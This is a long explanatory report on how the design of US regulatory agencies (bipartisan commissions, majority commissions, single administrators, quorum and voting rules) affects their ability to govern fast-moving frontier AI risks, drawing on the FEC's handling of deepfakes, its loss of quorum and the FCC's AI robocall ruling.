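# How the Design of Regulatory Agencies Affects Their Ability to Govern Fast-Moving AI Risks

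## What are the parts of an agency's design, and why does AI put them under strain?

A regulatory agency is a public body that makes and enforces rules in a field such as banking, broadcasting or medicines, using powers a legislature has given it. In the United States, Congress creates each agency by statute, and the statute usually sets out who runs it, how its leaders vote, who can dismiss them and where its money comes from. Lawyers and political scientists call these choices agency design. Congress has been making them since 1887, when it set up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate the railways.

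Governments now face the same choices for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers make. The United States has no federal regulator for these models, though several bills before Congress in December 2026 would create one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023), the conventional view is that a regulator's structure affects the policy it produces. Structure is only part of the problem. In *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, Huq (2026) also asks which part of the technology the law should target (computing power, data or models) and what legal form the regulation should take. Whatever a government decides on those points, it needs an institution able to carry out the decision.

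### From statute to rule

The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that legislators delegate rulemaking largely because agencies employ people with technical knowledge that Congress lacks. A valid rule binds people as firmly as a statute does. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that an agency making such rules "stands in the place of Congress and makes law". Critics object that the officials who write rules are less directly accountable to voters than members of Congress are. Congress can partly answer this objection by drafting more precise statutes, which leave the agency less discretion. But a detailed statute on AI goes out of date as easily as a detailed rule, and only another act of Congress can update it.

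Agencies write rules with the force of law through a process called rulemaking, which has a default procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Agency staff first draft a proposal. If the rule is "significant", most agencies must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office. OIRA's staff check the draft against the President's policies, review the agency's cost-benefit analysis, and ask other departments for their views. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment on it, typically for at least 30 days.

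Agency staff read the comments and revise the draft. The White House and other departments then review it again before publication (Dudley 2021, *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process*). The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and responses to the comments, and the rule generally cannot take effect for another 30 days.

Congress and the courts can block or overturn a rule after it is published. Congress can overturn it by joint resolution, for which the Congressional Review Act provides a fast-track procedure, or forbid the agency to spend money enforcing it. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. A court can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

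An agency must normally follow this same procedure to amend or repeal a rule, so correcting an outdated rule can take as long as writing it did. However, an agency may issue guidance without asking for comment, though guidance lacks the binding force of a rule. It may also go straight to a final rule when the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

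### The choices open to Congress

Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, read the statutes of 81 federal agencies and found no single feature that every supposedly independent agency shared. They concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum, although textbooks often divide them into "executive" agencies under the President's control and "independent" ones outside it. Congress can therefore pick most features of an AI regulator separately.

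One part of an agency's design is the number of people who lead it. In a single-administrator agency one person makes the decisions, while in a multimember commission the members vote. US financial regulators vary widely in this respect. Brookings' *Who should regulate* lists one head at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, three at the regulator of credit unions, five at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and seven at the Federal Reserve Board. The case for a commission is that its members deliberate, bring more expertise and pass on what they know to newcomers, but groups are slow.

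If Congress chooses a commission, it may add a partisan-balance requirement, which limits how many members may belong to one party. From the start, no more than three of the ICC's five commissioners could come from the same party. About half of the multimember agencies in Datla and Revesz's survey have a similar rule. Such limits are supposed to bring in different viewpoints, and party does seem to matter. Datla and Revesz cite a study of nine agencies by Daniel Ho, who found that commissioners' party affiliation strongly predicted their votes, even holding constant the party of the President who appointed them.

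The requirement also makes vacancies last longer, since a President has little reason to hurry when the empty seat must go to the other party. A cap on one party's seats also doesn't guarantee that the other party will have any. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* lists nine boards and commissions, including the SEC, that were operating with no opposition-party members.

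Commissions also need voting rules. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be in office or present for the body to act. A separate threshold sets how many votes a decision needs, and a deadlock is a vote in which neither side reaches that number. Even a majority sometimes cannot act if the chair controls the staff and agenda. Phillips recounts a dispute at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, where three Democratic board members tried and failed to publish a request for information, although they outnumbered the Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams. The staff reported to McWilliams, who also controlled the agenda, and the agency's general counsel refused to send the document to the Federal Register. In most commissions the President chooses the chair and can demote that person at will, which gives the President some control over how the chair's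 powers are used.

Fixed terms weaken that control. Members of the Federal Reserve Board serve 14 years and members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seven, and their terms expire at different times, so a new President inherits members whom earlier Presidents chose. Long terms build expertise, though they may also leave members more dependent on staff and more open to industry influence. Removal protection goes further by letting the President dismiss an official only for a stated cause, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2013 Datla and Revesz counted 23 agencies with such a clause, all but four of them led by multi-member bodies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's clause, which largely closed off this option. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) analyses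 the ruling.

Funding is another part of an agency's design. An earlier edition of *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* contrasts the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, whose budgets Congress sets, with other financial regulators, which set their own budgets and raise most of the money from fees. Annual appropriations let Congress punish an agency it dislikes. Fees remove this means of control, but they tie the agency's income to the industry it oversees.

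White House review, which OIRA carries out, can likewise vary from agency to agency. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether a President could impose it on agencies with removal protection. Datla and Revesz argue that he can, unless Congress has exempted the agency by statute.

The last part of an agency's design is its place in government. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US technology-policy group, compares three locations for an AI body. A standalone agency would gather expertise in one place and could respond more flexibly, but it would take time and money to build and might struggle to recruit. An office inside an existing department could use that department's staff and legal powers but might inherit its narrow outlook. A White House unit could coordinate the others but could not regulate directly. Kelly's *Paths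 to an AI Agency* (2024) examines how several US agencies began and finds that Congress and Presidents tend to assemble them from existing units, often in response to a crisis. The obvious unit to build an AI agency from is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the Commerce Department.

### Five designs and four standards

In practice these choices come in familiar bundles. Five of them cover most of what a government might try with frontier AI.

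| Design | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split bipartisan commission | Equal numbers from two parties, so that neither can act alone | Federal Election Commission: six members, four votes needed |
| Majority-controlled commission | An odd number of members, usually with a majority from the President's party | Federal Communications Commission: five members |
| Single-administrator agency | One head | Food and Drug Administration |
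| Supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) | A private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, under a government agency's supervision | FINRA, which oversees securities brokers under the SEC |
| Direct White House control | The President, who instructs existing departments | President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI |

An agency's design can be judged by its speed, durability, legitimacy and resistance to capture. Speed is how quickly a regulator moves from noticing a risk to making a binding decision about it. Durability is how well a rule survives court challenges, changes of government and changes in the technology. Legitimacy means that those affected have good reason to accept the regulator's decisions, because the regulator has legal authority, follows fair procedure and answers to the public. A regulator is captured when it persistently favours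 the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's. Capture comes in degrees. The Tobin Project argues that full capture is probably rare, and some agencies have very likely resisted capture better than others, so a designer can hope to improve resistance.

The standards conflict with each other, as the fight over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) illustrates. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis. It gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term and protection from removal, and funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. This design favoured speed, because one director can settle a rule without finding a majority, and resistance to capture, because a protected budget leaves lenders and their allies in Congress fewer ways to apply pressure.

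Senate Republicans wanted a board, which their side argued would make rules fairer and more balanced and give businesses certainty and continuity. This was an argument from legitimacy and durability. In December 2011 the senators blocked President Obama's nominee for director, and Republican leader Mitch McConnell said they would block anyone, under any President, until the structure changed.

Datla and Revesz suspected that many opponents wanted a board partly because they disliked the rules they expected from the bureau, and a board might write rules more slowly or fail to agree on any. A dispute about an agency's structure can really be about policy, and this is probably true for AI too. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the President could fire the bureau's director at will, so an agency that Congress had designed to be independent of the White House could now change course with each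 election.

### The pacing problem

Every regulator works with somewhat old information. The pacing problem occurs when a technology changes so much faster than the law that this information is badly out of date before a rule takes effect. For AI, this lag can be roughly quantified.

The numbers come from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Its staff determine how long a skilled person needs for a task, then see whether a model can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon reflects how hard the task is for people, not how long the model runs. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every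 3.6 months on tasks drawn largely from software work.

If the length of the tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times during an 18-month rulemaking. By the end, models will handle tasks 32 times as long as could the models that the agency's staff studied at the start. A three-year rulemaking spans ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. In general, the factor is 2 to the power of *t*/3.6, where *t* is the length of the rulemaking in months.

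It is also worth trying the slower trend in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

| Time taken | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (30 days of comment and a 30-day wait) | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
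| 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| 36 months | 1,024 times | 35 times |

The first row counts only the two usual waiting periods, not the time needed for drafting, analysis or review. An agency could more or less keep up at that pace, but not at the pace shown in the other rows.

None of these figures measures danger. The likelihood that a model will hurt anyone depends on the task, who is using the model and what safeguards are in place, so a model that can finish a software task 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as likely to cause harm. The multiple is also an unreliable measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. *General capability and capabilities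 generally have no good y-axis* argues more generally that a benchmark may rank models correctly without showing how many times better one is than another, since a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

METR's tasks may also differ from real work. They are tidy and self-contained, and METR itself reports that models do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to calculate that extrapolations of METR's trend exceed the real horizon by factors of 33 and 41, at an 80% success rate. By Naam's calculations, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The speed-up may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software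 can check the answers.

The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings behind METR's estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A doubling time 10% shorter or longer would put the 18-month multiple between 23 and 47.

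No one knows whether this pace will last. *METR time horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Growth could even speed up, because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR report on the developer Anthropic. According to that report, Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, though with wide uncertainty, and there was no sign of a bottleneck.

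It would be unwise to base a policy on the number 32, and the concern about pace does not depend on it. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, an 18-month rulemaking spans a sixfold change. A rule that names particular tests or levels of ability will probably need revising soon after it takes effect, through the same rulemaking procedure. An agency can reduce the need for revisions by putting lasting duties in the rule, such as a duty to test models before release, and leaving the technical detail to guidance, but guidance is much harder to enforce.

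### Risks that need a rule and risks that need an order

How quickly an agency needs to act depends on the risk. Some risks call for standing duties on all developers to test new models, protect them from theft and report accidents. These duties belong in a rule because companies need to know them in advance and every competitor should face the same ones. Delaying the rule does harm, but taking a few months for public comment may produce a better rule that is easier to defend in court.

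Other risks leave no time for that. Suppose testers discover that a model already on sale gives working help with attacks on hospital computer systems, or a developer learns that thieves have copied a dangerous model. To be useful, the agency has to order the specific company to suspend access or secure its systems within days. It can do so only if a statute already gives it the power, and it needs staff who can judge the evidence quickly. How fast the order can go out then depends on the agency's structure. A single administrator can sign it the same day, while a commission needs a quorum, enough votes, and a chair willing to put the matter on the agenda.

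## Why do evenly split bipartisan commissions deadlock?

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the civil regulator of money in US federal elections. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The President appoints its six members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. According to *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025), a briefing for Congress, the decisions that need four votes include making or repealing a rule, opening an investigation, going to court, and issuing an advisory opinion, which tells someone whether a planned activity would be legal.

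The law only caps each party's seats, but in practice Democrats and Republicans have held three each, so neither side can act without a vote from the other. The law also requires four votes however many members are in office, so an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against.

### The arithmetic of four votes

Suppose three members of a commission favour a rule on AI, three oppose it, and it needs four votes to pass. At least one opponent must then switch sides. If each opponent independently does so with probability 0.1, the chance that none does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the rule passes about 27% of the time. If one opponent leaves and the seat stays empty, the rule is less likely to pass, because its supporters still need a fourth vote and only two opponents remain who could provide it. With two members on each side, both opponents must switch, and the chance drops to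 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

| Members in office | Opponents who must cross | Chance of passing if each decides independently | Chance if opponents all move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 3 against | 1 of 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 3 for, 2 against | 1 of 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 for, 3 against | 2 of 3 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 2 of 2 | 1% | 10% |

The independent figures rest on the assumptions that supporters always vote for the rule and that opponents decide independently of one another. In practice, commissioners talk to each other and often owe their seats to the same party leaders. In the last column, opponents all vote the same way. Such party discipline lowers a rule's chances when it needs only one opponent's vote and raises them when it needs two, though the chances are poor in both cases.

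The 0.1 chance of each opponent crossing is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were 0.21, a full commission would pass about half of its contested rules. So an even split doesn't have to produce deadlock, and for years it seldom did at the FEC. Ann Ravel, then a Democratic commissioner, reported in *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017) that ties had risen from about 3% of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 to about 30% in 2016, although the voting rule stayed the same.

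The most likely explanation for the change is the choice of commissioners. Garrett notes that congressional leaders reportedly suggest nominees to the President. Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* (2026) dates the trouble to 2008. It says McConnell saw then that he could hinder enforcement by securing the appointment of people who shared his dislike of disclosure rules. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, so this is one side's version. But three dependable members can block anything, so a leader of either party who likes the status quo has good reason to pick people who won't vote with the other side.

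### The deepfake petition

In May 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for rules on deepfakes in campaign advertising. A deepfake is AI-generated audio or video that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. In June, before anyone had proposed a rule, the commission split 3–3 on whether to ask the public for comments on the petition.

The legal dispute was about an old ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation", under which a candidate may not pretend to speak or act on behalf of another candidate in a way that damages the other candidate. Public Citizen argued that a deepfake of an opponent does this, since it passes off its maker's words as the opponent's own. Republican commissioners, Allen Dickerson in particular, read the ban more narrowly. They thought it covered posing as a rival's campaign, for example by sending letters on forged letterhead, but not lying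 about what a rival said. They argued that Congress would have to say so if it wanted the FEC to police deceptive content, and that a broader reading would raise free-speech problems.

Both readings are defensible, and the narrow one has some merit because the statute concerns who is speaking and does not prohibit falsehood in general. Even if the other commissioners could have outvoted the Republicans, the commission would have had to defend a deepfake rule in court.

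Public Citizen filed a fuller petition in July 2023, and in August the commissioners agreed unanimously to take comments. The tie had delayed this step by about seven weeks. The commission then took another 13 months to reach a decision. In September 2024 it declined to start a rulemaking and instead issued an interpretive rule, a form of guidance, stating that the existing ban applies whatever technology someone uses, including AI. The rule created no new duties and left the hard question of when a deepfake counts as fraudulent misrepresentation to individual cases. The Federal Communications Commission had already ruled in February 2024 that existing law covered robocalls with AI-generated voices.

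The whole process took 16 months. At METR's older rate of doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI could complete would have grown about fivefold in that time.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

In early 2025 the FEC began to lose the commissioners it needed to hold even a tied vote. Republican Sean Cooksey resigned in January to work for Vice President Vance. President Trump then dismissed Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic chair, who disputed his power to do so. When Dickerson left at the end of April, three members remained, and the commission had no quorum from 1 May. The last Republican, Trey Trainor, left that October to run for Congress.

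The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, for six to nine months each time. A year after the latest loss, Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that the commission could not resolve enforcement cases or audits, make rules, issue advisory opinions or take part in most lawsuits. Staff still reviewed campaigns' financial reports, answered questions and accepted complaints, so Public Citizen's claim that the agency "closed its doors" in October 2025 is too strong.

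The gap covered most of the 2026 midterm campaign. In July two members of Congress, one from each party, asked the FEC for help with AI chatbots, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). The commission had only two members left and could not have made a rule in response even if both had wanted to.

Published figures for the FEC's backlog differ because they count all open enforcement cases on different dates. Public Citizen reports that the backlog doubled from 154 cases to 307, which are the counts in the FEC's *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2025* (2025) and, a year later, its *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2026* (2026). NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) quotes Broussard as saying that it went from 190 to 195, which are the counts for two consecutive quarters in between, from the FEC's *Status of Enforcement 4th Qtr 2025* (2025) and *Status of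 Enforcement First Quarter 2026* (2026). The FEC's *Status of Enforcement 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) covers the remaining quarter.

| End of quarter | Open cases | Staff reports awaiting the commission |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 154 | 63 |
| September 2025 | 190 | 82 |
| December 2025 | 195 | 102 |
| March 2026 | 253 | 137 |
| June 2026 | 307 | 157 |

The right-hand column is the better measure of what the missing quorum held up, because many of the other cases were still with staff. The FEC usually updated that column some weeks after the quarter ended. Even so, of the 154 cases the FEC closed in fiscal year 2025, when it had a quorum for seven months, it closed only one between July and September 2025. It closed none in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Between April and June 2026, 54 new cases arrived, accounting for the entire rise in open cases from 253 to 307.

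Public Citizen calls the backlog of 307 an all-time record, but the FEC's official biography, *Shana M. Broussard*, mentions a backlog of more than 450 after an earlier loss of quorum. Broussard cut that backlog by 60% in a year. Backlogs can be reduced, but lost time is harder to recover because the FEC has five years to seek civil penalties. Its June 2026 list of cases approaching that limit has 95 entries.

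Some disputes have moved to the courts, because people can sue when the commission doesn't act on their complaints. Lee Goodman, a Republican and former FEC chair, told NOTUS that the extra lawsuits were the greatest drawback of having no quorum. Courts are a partial substitute, but judges decide one case at a time and can't write a general rule for the next election.

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but the nominations sat largely idle until November. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that former Republican commissioners urged the Senate's Republican leader to hurry, warning that Democrats could block the nominees "indefinitely" after taking control of the chamber in January. A Senate committee approved both nominees on a party-line vote on 1 December.

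*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December. That morning the commission still had two members and no quorum. The reform group Issue One published its announcement, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026), before the vote.

Confirmation would give the FEC two Republicans and two Democrats, as in the bottom row of the first table. Every decision would need all four votes, so any one member could block it. The commission would also return with fewer experienced staff. It estimates that it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in fiscal 2026.

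Any commission can lose its quorum if a President leaves seats empty. A five-member commission with a quorum of three, for example, would lose it after three departures. An evenly split commission has more trouble making decisions once its quorum is restored, because its quorum equals the number of votes it needs to decide anything. If only the minimum number of members are present, every one of them must agree.

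### From deadlock to deregulation

The FEC can act when a commissioner votes with the other party. In March 2024, Dara Lindenbaum, a Democrat, joined the three Republicans to approve an advisory opinion for Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group. The opinion allowed campaigns to plan door-to-door canvassing with outside groups that can raise unlimited money, without the cost counting as a contribution to the campaign. Donald Trump's presidential campaign later relied heavily on such groups, including Elon Musk's America PAC.

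Breaking a deadlock can loosen regulation as well as tighten it. Commissioners may be more likely to cross over for proposals in one direction than in the other. If each opponent of a stricter rule has a 10% chance of crossing over and each opponent of a looser one has a 30% chance, a full commission will pass 27% of the stricter proposals and 66% of the looser ones. At those rates, the rules will loosen over many votes. Tightening them again also takes four votes, so a change made possible by a single defector can last long after that person's term ends.

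One episode can't establish that evenly split commissions generally drift this way, and a defector could equally come from the other side, but it complicates the idea that an even split resists capture. A company that wants to prevent new AI rules needs only three of six commissioners on its side, and with a fourth it can get existing rules relaxed.

### Would the case for an even split hold for AI?

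The best reason for the FEC's design is that the agency regulates the politicians who choose its members. A party that controlled the commission could investigate the other party's candidates in the middle of a campaign and overlook its own. Because no party can hold more than three seats and an investigation needs four votes, at least one commissioner from outside that party must agree before an investigation can start. Democrats who favour enforcement make this argument too. Broussard and other FEC commissioners discussed the structure on a podcast hosted by the election lawyer Jan Baran, and the episode's summary says that the design, "though challenging, prevents the weaponization of campaign finance enforcement".

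It is hard to know how much abuse the rule has prevented, since an agency that seldom acts has few chances to abuse its power. The divided commission still closed between 116 and 245 cases a year from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, and even Public Citizen, a critic, accepts that it dealt with the most egregious violations. But those cases took an average of 584 to 852 days to close, depending on the year.

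The argument for requiring cross-party votes applies only partly to AI. AI developers are not political parties, and neither party gains an obvious electoral advantage from a finding that a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers. A President's appointees could still use an AI regulator for partisan ends, by going easy on a friendly company or threatening one whose chatbot gives answers they dislike. A cross-party vote would be a real safeguard in those decisions, but it would be much less useful in deciding whether a developer has protected its models from theft.

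A tie would also have different consequences at an AI commission than at the FEC. When the FEC ties on a complaint, a political speaker goes unpunished, which people who put free speech first can reasonably accept. If an AI commission tied on whether to suspend a dangerous model, the model would stay on sale. The harm could spread well beyond the company and its customers, and a later vote might not undo it.

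Deadlock could also disrupt everyday management. Accountable.US (2023), an advocacy group, cites criticism that the FEC's commissioners often cannot agree even on personnel, and that important posts have stayed empty for years. An AI regulator with the same problem would struggle to hire people who can evaluate a new model.

If Republicans and Democrats don't divide neatly over AI safety, members will often cross over and an even split will do little damage. If each opposing member had a 0.5 probability of crossing over, a full commission would pass 88% of contested rules. But Congress would be relying on the issue to stay that way for decades. Reserving seats for each party would also give party leaders the same reason they have at the FEC to look for members who will reliably block action.

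Congress could instead change the effect of a tie. If a developer needed the commission's approval before releasing a model, a 3–3 vote would block the release. The commission would still deadlock, but the public would be better protected against a dangerous release. However, three commissioners could also hold up a developer's harmless product for political reasons.

### Cross-party votes without a veto

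Some US states have tried to design redistricting commissions that get the benefits of cross-party agreement without letting one party block everything. The partisan stakes in drawing electoral districts are at least as high as those at the FEC.

Michigan's commission has 13 citizens: four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who belong to neither party. Adopting a map normally takes a majority that includes at least two members of each group. If no map gets that support, the members rank the competing proposals. The proposal with the most points wins, provided that enough members from outside its sponsor's party rank it in the top half. If none qualifies, the secretary of state picks one at random. A party that refuses to compromise therefore can't preserve the status quo, and risks ending up with a map it likes less than the compromise. In December 2021 the commission adopted all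 its maps by the ordinary cross-party vote.

Ohio left more power with the parties. Its seven-member commission is made up of politicians and their appointees, and five of the members in 2021 were Republicans. A map for the state legislature needs at least two votes from each major party to last the usual ten years. Without those votes, a simple majority can pass a map that lasts four years, which is what the Republicans did. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected the commission's legislative maps five times, and a federal court then ordered the state to use one of the rejected maps for the 2022 election.

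Michigan's process was clearly smoother than Ohio's, but the voting rule doesn't fully explain the difference, because Michigan also had citizens draw the maps while Ohio left the job to politicians with a direct stake in the result. Although the parties had agreed on Michigan's maps, federal judges struck down 13 Detroit-area districts in December 2023 because the commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing them.

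Michigan's fallback shows how a statute can call for cross-party support and still guarantee a decision. Random selection would be a poor way to choose safety rules, but an AI commission could have a fallback suited to emergencies. For example, its staff could be allowed to suspend a model for 30 days unless four commissioners voted to lift the order. A 3–3 tie would then leave the suspension in force while the commissioners continued deliberating.

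## Do commissions with a built-in majority do better?

Congress can avoid an even split by giving a commission an odd number of seats. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Presidents normally fill three of the seats from their own party, which can then adopt a rule by three votes to two.

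Suppose again that each opponent has a 10% chance of voting for a rule and that supporters always vote for it. With three supporters and two opponents, the FCC passes every rule, while the FEC passes only 19% because it needs a fourth vote. The five-member design is also more likely to pass rules when a seat is empty. With two supporters and two opponents, the FCC needs at least one opponent's vote, which it gets 19% of the time. The FEC needs both opponents' votes, which it gets 1% of the time.

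### The chair's share of power

The chair has more influence than the other members, even though all their votes count equally. *Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) traces the chair's dominance to a 1949 report by the Hoover Commission, which was set up to reorganise the federal government. The Commission called administration by a group inefficient and recommended leaving the running of each agency to its chair. Presidents Truman and Kennedy adopted this recommendation at many commissions. Chairs now hire and promote staff, divide up the budget and decide what comes to a vote. One FCC chair barred career staff from talking to the other commissioners without permission.

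Controlling the agenda mainly gives a chair the power to block action. Phillips's *Commission Chairs* cites a study of 9,279 FCC orders in which the chair departed even partly from the majority only 119 times, or 1.28%. This is because chairs rarely call votes they would lose. Phillips also found that the other members have some statutory power to restrain the chair in fewer than one in five commissions. When the President picks a chair from the sitting members, the Senate usually has no vote on the choice, according to the article *Chairpointment*.

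So a commission of this kind works more like a single-administrator agency than you would expect of a five-member body. The chair can set staff to work on an AI rule immediately, or stall one they don't want, as the FDIC dispute showed.

Members other than the chair are also leaving sooner. Feinstein and Zaring collected the service records of 684 commissioners at eleven agencies and found that non-chairs' average service fell from 6.0 years for those appointed in the 1980s to 3.9 years for those appointed in the 2010s. Chairs' average service was about the same in the 2000s and 2010s as in the 1980s and 1990s. Feinstein and Zaring suspect that members leave because the job has lost its power, which is plausible but hard to prove from timing alone. At the FCC, service has lengthened slightly since the 1980s. Where service has shortened, commissioners have less time to learn a technical subject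 and depend more on staff who answer to the chair.

### When the majority goes missing

The built-in majority exists only when the seats are full. The FCC's Republican chair left on the day President Biden took office in January 2021, leaving two members from each party. Biden nominated Gigi Sohn that October, but the Senate never confirmed her, and she withdrew in March 2023. Democrats gained their third vote when Anna Gomez took her seat in September 2023, 32 months into Biden's term.

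The FCC still made decisions that both parties supported. In November 2022, all four members voted to stop approving new equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds. An AI commission split 2–2 could probably also act if the parties agreed about a threat, but contested rules would have to wait.

If more members leave, a commission can lose its quorum and be unable to act. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists 15 commissions that lacked a quorum at some point between January and early October 2025. One was the board that hears federal employees' appeals, which had already gone five years without a quorum starting in 2017. The FCC lost its quorum on 6 June 2025, when two resignations left it with two members, and regained it later that month after the Senate confirmed Olivia Trusty.

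An agency with one head is less exposed to this problem. If the head leaves, the President can usually appoint an acting replacement under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, but with a few exceptions the act doesn't cover commissioners.

Congress can reduce the effect of vacancies. Many statutes let commissioners stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives, though this doesn't help when someone resigns. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three members to act, but when vacancies leave only two, those two can act for six months.

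Other commissions have worked around the problem themselves, because almost half of the 76 that Bednar and Phillips surveyed have no quorum rule in their statutes. The regulator of credit unions, for example, decided that its one remaining member could act alone. That kept the agency running but gave up the group decision-making that Congress had chosen. According to Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies*, most statutes that do set a quorum require a majority of all seats, including empty ones. A statute for an AI commission could keep that rule for ordinary business and let two members issue short-term emergency orders.

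### The cloned Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI-cloned voice of President Biden told them to stay home. FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel proposed a response on 31 January. The commission adopted it on 2 February and released it on 8 February as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The ruling confirmed that existing robocall law covers AI-generated voices. It took effect on release, 18 days after the calls, whereas the FEC spent 16 months on its deepfake petition.

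The difference in speed says little about the number of seats. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) describes the decision as "unanimous, bipartisan", so an evenly split commission with the same members' views would have passed it too. Several other things made the FCC's job easier:

- The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The FEC's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation fitted deepfakes less clearly.
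- The FCC issued a declaratory ruling, which explains what existing law means. The FEC's petitioners wanted a new rule.
- The FCC had a head start. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that 26 state attorneys general and a carriers' trade group had urged it to act.
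- Robocallers have few political friends, while a rule on campaign deepfakes would bind the politicians who help choose the FEC's members.

The ruling was also narrower than it sounded. The FCC (2024) announced that the ruling made the voice cloning used in common robocall scams illegal. But calls with AI voices remain legal if they meet the restrictions that already apply to recorded ones, such as getting consent, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The ruling doesn't settle the law for good either, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial judges hearing private suits under the 1991 act need not follow the FCC's reading of it.

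The FCC moved more slowly on new duties. In September 2024, seven months after the ruling, it published a proposed rule with the same title. According to the FCC's summary, the rule would define AI-generated calls, require callers to be open about using them, and protect helpful uses of the technology.

A majority can start a contested rulemaking without delay, but it has to last long enough to finish the rule. In July 2024, the FCC voted 3–2 to propose Rosenworcel's rule requiring broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements, over the objections of both Republican commissioners. The FEC had earlier tied 3–3 on whether even to invite comments about campaign deepfakes. But the FCC had not finished its rule when Rosenworcel left in January 2025 and a Republican took over as chair.

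### Do the other party's seats go to real opponents?

A limit on one party's seats would achieve little if Presidents could fill the remaining seats with sympathisers from the other party. Many people thought Presidents did this. A 1976 report for a Senate committee criticised Presidents of both parties for avoiding giving these seats to "bona fide, honest-to-God" opponents.

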